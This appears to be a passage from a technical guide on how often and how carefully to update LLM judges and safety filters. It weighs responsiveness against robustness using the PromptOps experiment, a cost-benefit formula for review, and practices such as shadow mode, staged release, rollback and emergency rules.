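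The best fix depends on why edits are moving to higher tiers. If most of them went to Tier 3 because the suite had no voucher cases, labelling 50 voucher answers will help more than adding a second reviewer. If the noise limit is the cause, the shop may have set it below the judge's ordinary variation.

A team also needs a way to move a type of change to a lower risk tier. Kang requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. Twenty clean deployments are limited evidence of safety, because even if 14% of such changes were harmful, 20 in a row would still be clean about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). A change to a judge may also seem clean because nobody noticed its errors.

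The shop could still use a rule like this for narrow types of change, such as swapping one late-parcel example for another. Staff would label a sample of live answers after each swap, so that a swap counts as clean only if someone has checked the results. After 20 good results, swaps of that kind would move from Tier 3 to Tier 2, and the first harmful one would move them back. Changes to the standard should never move down this way, because they are policy decisions, which a person should make even after a long record of good ones.

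## How quickly should a judge be updated?

Tests and approvals take time, and the team keeps using the old judge until they are finished. This creates a conflict between *responsiveness*, which means correcting a judge soon after it goes wrong, and *robustness*, which means keeping it accurate on more than the latest cases and blocking bad changes.

Suppose a postal strike fills the refund shop's queue with complaints about late parcels, and the judge fails many good answers to them. If the shop takes a month to update the judge, its managers see a misleading pass rate for the whole strike. If it rewrites the rubric overnight using only that week's answers, it may get a judge that grades answers about late parcels well but misgrades everything else once the strike ends.

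### An experiment with repeated updates

The PromptOps study by Kleinkop and colleagues tested this trade-off. It used 600 online-shop conversations in German and English, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. In each run, a judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the system received the average human score for each turn straight away. The researchers measured the judge's mean absolute error.

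The comparison covered five ways of revising the judge's prompt. One rewrites only the rubric. GEPA has a model reflect on the judge's mistakes and keeps several candidate prompts that do well on different cases. SIMBA adds rules and examples step by step. The other two only choose which examples to include, using different search methods. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and an open-weight Gemma 4 model. Using more tokens for revision didn't reliably help. With Gemma, the largest version of SIMBA used 40% more tokens than the medium one and was no more accurate.

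The system updated the prompt on a schedule, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The table gives the median error on one of the three types of stream.

| Revision method and judge | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewriting (large), Gemma | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
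| Example selection (large), Gemma | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| SIMBA (medium), Gemma | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Example selection (small), GPT | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The rewritten rubric gave the Gemma judge the lowest error before the shift and the highest after it, about 11% worse than the original prompt. Example selection kept the Gemma judge's error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. It was less steady on the other two types of stream, where its error ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and a smaller version of it with the GPT judge was mostly worse than the alternatives. SIMBA had the lowest error over the whole stream, at 0.51, so a method doesn't have to be steady to do well overall.

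Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become too specialized, though they did not establish this as the cause. Their default setup may also explain the slow recovery, because each update compared candidate prompts on the cases that the previous update had learned from. For the update at turn 265, those cases were turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. On another type of stream, the GPT judge with a medium rubric rewriter had an error of 1.10 just after the shift and 1.33 after that update, more than twice the original prompt's error. Its error fell to 0.44 only after the last update, whose comparison cases included some from after the shift. A team should therefore test an urgent edit on both old and new cases.

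The researchers also tried updating the judge when its error rose. The system averaged the error over the latest 20 or 50 turns and started an update if the average reached 0.4 or 0.6. It then needed a full window of new scores before it could update again. With rubric rewriting and the GPT judge, the most responsive setting (20 turns and 0.4) had an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the schedule. The least responsive setting did worse than the schedule, at 0.56. With GEPA, the most responsive setting had an error of 0.49, but the paper gives the schedule's error as both 0.59 and 0.55, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

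The responsive trigger may have performed better partly because it updated the judge more often. Its threshold of 0.4 is close to the judge's ordinary error, and its 20-turn window allows up to 25 updates in 500 turns, while the schedule made six. The study did not test a schedule with the same number of updates as the trigger.

Real teams would also have worse information, because human labels arrive late, cover only some cases and contain mistakes. The study used one benchmark and repeated each condition three times. It had no human approval step, and the medium rubric rewriter chose among its candidates using only 16 cases. The results support watching for errors and responding quickly, but they don't show how long a team should spend on review.

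### When review is worth the delay

System administrators have a similar problem with security patches. A patch may be faulty, but an unpatched computer is open to attack. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) proposed installing a patch once the expected cost of a break-in reaches the cost of installing the patch plus the expected cost of a faulty one. Of the 112 patches the researchers examined, vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 (18%). Half of those problems came to light within 17.5 days. The researchers suggested waiting 10 or 30 days, because the risk of an undiscovered fault fell more slowly after those points.

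Waiting helps with patches because other people install them first and report the faults. It could help with a vendor's new model for the same reason. But nobody else is testing the refund shop's new rubric, so waiting helps only if someone uses the time to examine the change.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for judges. Review is worth its delay if

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,C > d\,D + R$$

$p_0$ is the probability that a change that passed its tests is still bad, and $p_1$ is the probability that a bad change goes live after review. $C$ is the cost of a bad change, $d$ is the daily cost of keeping the outdated judge, $D$ is the number of days the review takes, and $R$ is the cost of the reviewer's time.

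The table applies the rule to three invented cases. In each, 10% of tested changes are bad. Review takes three days and stops 60% of the bad changes, which lowers the probability of releasing one from 10% to 4%. The first column is for a judge that feeds a dashboard and raises too many false alarms. The other two are for a live safety filter on a mental-health chatbot, first when it blocks too many harmless replies and then when it has started to let dangerous ones through.

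| | Dashboard | Filter that is too strict | Filter that lets harm through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad change | $2,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain from review (6% of that cost) | $120 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Daily cost of the outdated judge | $30 | $500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of three days' delay | $90 | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| Reviewer's time | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Review before release? | No | Yes | No |

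For the dashboard, review costs $190 and gains $120, so the team should rely on its tests. The strict filter needs a review, because a bad change could do far more damage than three more days of unnecessary blocking. When the filter lets harm through, the team should rely on its tests instead of waiting for a review, even though a bad change would do just as much damage.

That does not mean releasing the change with no review at all. Solving the rule for $D$ gives the longest review worth waiting for:

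$$D_{\max} = \frac{(p_0 - p_1)\,C - R}{d}$$

For the filter that lets harm through, the longest worthwhile wait for a reviewer is $11,800 / $20,000 per day, or about 14 hours, so a reviewer who can look at the change within an hour or two is still well worth waiting for. For the strict filter, the limit is almost 24 days.

A rough estimate of the cost of a dangerous reply to a distressed user is often enough, though nobody can put a precise price on it. With a three-day review, the better choice for the filter changes when the outdated judge costs about $3,900 a day, so the team only has to decide whether the true cost is clearly above or below that. The probabilities are harder to estimate. A team can start with the share of its past changes that it later had to reverse and how often reviewers object to the deliberately harmful edits described earlier.

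The rule doesn't apply to changes to the standard, which still need the owner's approval. The shop can get that approval faster by phoning the owner.

### Making the choice less costly

A team can also take measures to reduce the harm from updating a judge too early or too late. Each measure reduces one of these errors and has its own drawback.

| Measure | Error it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
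| Silent trial | Approving a change that fails on live cases | Delay, and fees for running two judges |
| Staged release | Exposing every user to a bad change | Most users keep the old judge's faults for longer |
| Automatic rollback | Leaving a bad change in place | A false alarm can undo a good change |
| Emergency change | Leaving a dangerous judge in place | A less thoroughly checked change goes live |
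| Batching | Approving edits hastily, one after another | Finished fixes wait for the next release |
| Cooling-off period | Reacting to noise or an unusual week | A slow response to a second problem |

### Running the new judge silently

In a silent trial, often called *shadow mode*, the new judge scores live cases and the team records its verdicts without acting on them. The team uses the results to decide whether to release the new judge. The same parallel scoring also keeps score histories comparable after a model change.

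Makers of live filters commonly provide a way to log problems without blocking anything. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other businesses, has new rules log suspicious requests for a week before they start blocking, according to its *change log*. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which an AI safety filter reports what it finds but takes no action.

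*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that silent trials (shadow mode) find problems that tests miss. It tested software updates for robots and other AI agents with physical bodies. In each run, shadow mode exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from the agents' policies that isolated tests had missed. Some of these problems were caused by timing on live systems, which matters less for a judge. But a judge also receives new kinds of cases in live use, so the result probably applies to judges in part.

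A small team can learn very little about missed failures from a short trial. If the refund shop has 50 conversations a day and 2% of the chatbot's answers are flawed, a week's trial will include about seven flawed answers. The trial also can't show what happens once people or software act on the verdicts. A silent judge at Netflix, for example, would never trigger the automatic revisions described earlier.

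### Staged release and rollback

A staged release first uses the new judge's verdicts for a small share of cases. For changes to an application's prompt, Commey recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if pass rates or user satisfaction fall.

A drop in the pass rate doesn't work as a trigger for rolling back a judge, because the judge produces the pass rate. The system would undo a stricter judge that corrected an earlier mistake and keep one that was too lenient. Better triggers are a newly missed severe case, a jump in unreadable replies, or too many errors on a sample that people have labelled. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends setting such stopping criteria before a limited release begins.

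Staged release is better at limiting damage than at detecting it. At 1,000 answers a day, giving the new judge 10% of them for two days produces 200 verdicts, and only about four of those answers will be flawed. Staged release is also a poor choice when the old judge is dangerous. In the example of the filter that lets harm through, leaving 90% of users with the old filter for two days would cost $36,000, compared with an expected cost of $20,000 from a bad change with no review.

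The best evidence on these tradeoffs comes from ordinary prediction models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared policies for updating such models on 13 data streams, such as weather and airline records. The most careful policy put every retrained model through a two-stage trial on live cases and could roll it back. When one retraining counted as only one wrong prediction, removing the trial and rollback improved the overall result on 11 streams and worsened it on one. The trials had rejected many models that would have helped. The careful policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, but only when each retraining counted for much more. On one of these streams, it won when a retraining counted as 237 to 961 wrong predictions.

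The study's result is a useful warning against testing every easy update at length, but it probably understates the value of caution for judges. The retrained models learned from correct answers, while an edit to a judge may change what counts as correct. The study also counted all wrong predictions equally, but missing a dangerous reply is far worse than blocking a harmless one.

A fast rollback lowers $C$ in the rule, since a bad change does less harm if it is live for an hour instead of a week. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, which sells filters that protect AI systems from attack, keeps several fixed versions of its filter running at once, so it can roll back by sending requests to an earlier version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026)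 recommends restoring the whole configuration, not just the model. For the refund judge, that means restoring the prompt, rubric, model, parser and pass rule together, because an old parser may misread a new model's replies.

Sadeghian and colleagues warn that a rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for the update. If the old filter let dangerous replies through, the team should prepare another fallback, such as human review or a stricter temporary rule, before releasing the new filter.

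### Emergency changes

Cisco has two routes for updates. New models and changes to the logic that combines their results take days to weeks, including a silent trial. For urgent threats, staff write a *signature*, a rule that matches specific patterns in the text. They run it over all their stored prompts, read how the results differ from those of the previous set of rules, and release the signature to customers gradually. Signatures can be released faster because their effects are easier to predict than a new model's.

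A team with a judge can copy this arrangement. Suppose staff find that the refund chatbot has begun telling customers "you'll have your money back by Friday" whatever the policy says, and the live judge passes these answers. The shop could add a fixed rule that holds back any answer containing a promised payment date, and test it on last month's answers within minutes. It would then put a rewrite of check 2 through the normal process. Like ITIL's emergency changes, the temporary rule would get a lighter assessment at first. Someone should review it the next day, and it should expire on a set date unless a person renews it.

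An emergency can also lead teams to rush changes that aren't urgent. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a serious flaw in widely used web software when staff noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change triggered an old bug, which affected websites that accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic until staff reversed the change 25 minutes later (Cloudflare, 2025). Switching off the tool wasn't urgent, because the tool had no effect on customers, and a gradual release would probably have contained the damage. A team should therefore limit its emergency route to the change that stops the harm.

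### Batches and cooling-off periods

Batching means releasing several edits together on a regular schedule. Cloudflare releases new filter rules on a seven-day cycle, with emergency releases outside it. Batching edits to a judge gives the reviewer one longer session instead of many interruptions and puts fewer breaks in the score history. The team still has to test the edits separately and together.

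With weekly releases, a finished edit waits three and a half days on average. At the dashboard's $30 a day, the wait costs $105, so batching is worthwhile only if it saves more than $105 per edit in reviewing and retesting. For the filter that lets harm through, the same wait would cost $70,000.

A cooling-off period sets a minimum gap between updates, as the trigger's window did in the PromptOps experiment. The gap keeps a team from rewriting the rubric after every bad day, but a fixed period can also delay the fix for a real problem.

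Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on a data stream they built so that a real change followed soon after a period of corrupted data. In all 30 runs, a fixed pause of 5,000 cases after a rollback was still running when the real change arrived. A pause that ended once the data looked clean was over in time in all 30 runs, and accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed pause. The researchers designed this stream after their planned test had found no difference, so the result shows that a fixed pause can fail but not that it often does. The refund shop could similarly end a cooling-off period early if the judge misses a severe case.

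The delays from all these measures add up. If the shop needs four days to label new answers, three for review, seven for a silent trial and two for a staged release, an update takes 16 days. If customers' questions change every two weeks, each new judge will be out of date before it is fully in use. The careful policy proposed by Sadeghian and colleagues likewise needs to finish an update before the next change arrives. It did better than a policy of retraining at every alarm on two of the three streams that met this condition and on none of the four that did not, although one of the two wins disappeared with a different type of model.

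The shop can cut the total to 13 days if the reviewer reads the judges' disagreements during the silent trial. That is still too slow if the questions change every week. In that case, the shop would do better with a judge that is moderately accurate on every kind of question, like the Gemma judge with selected examples, than with one tuned closely to last week's questions.
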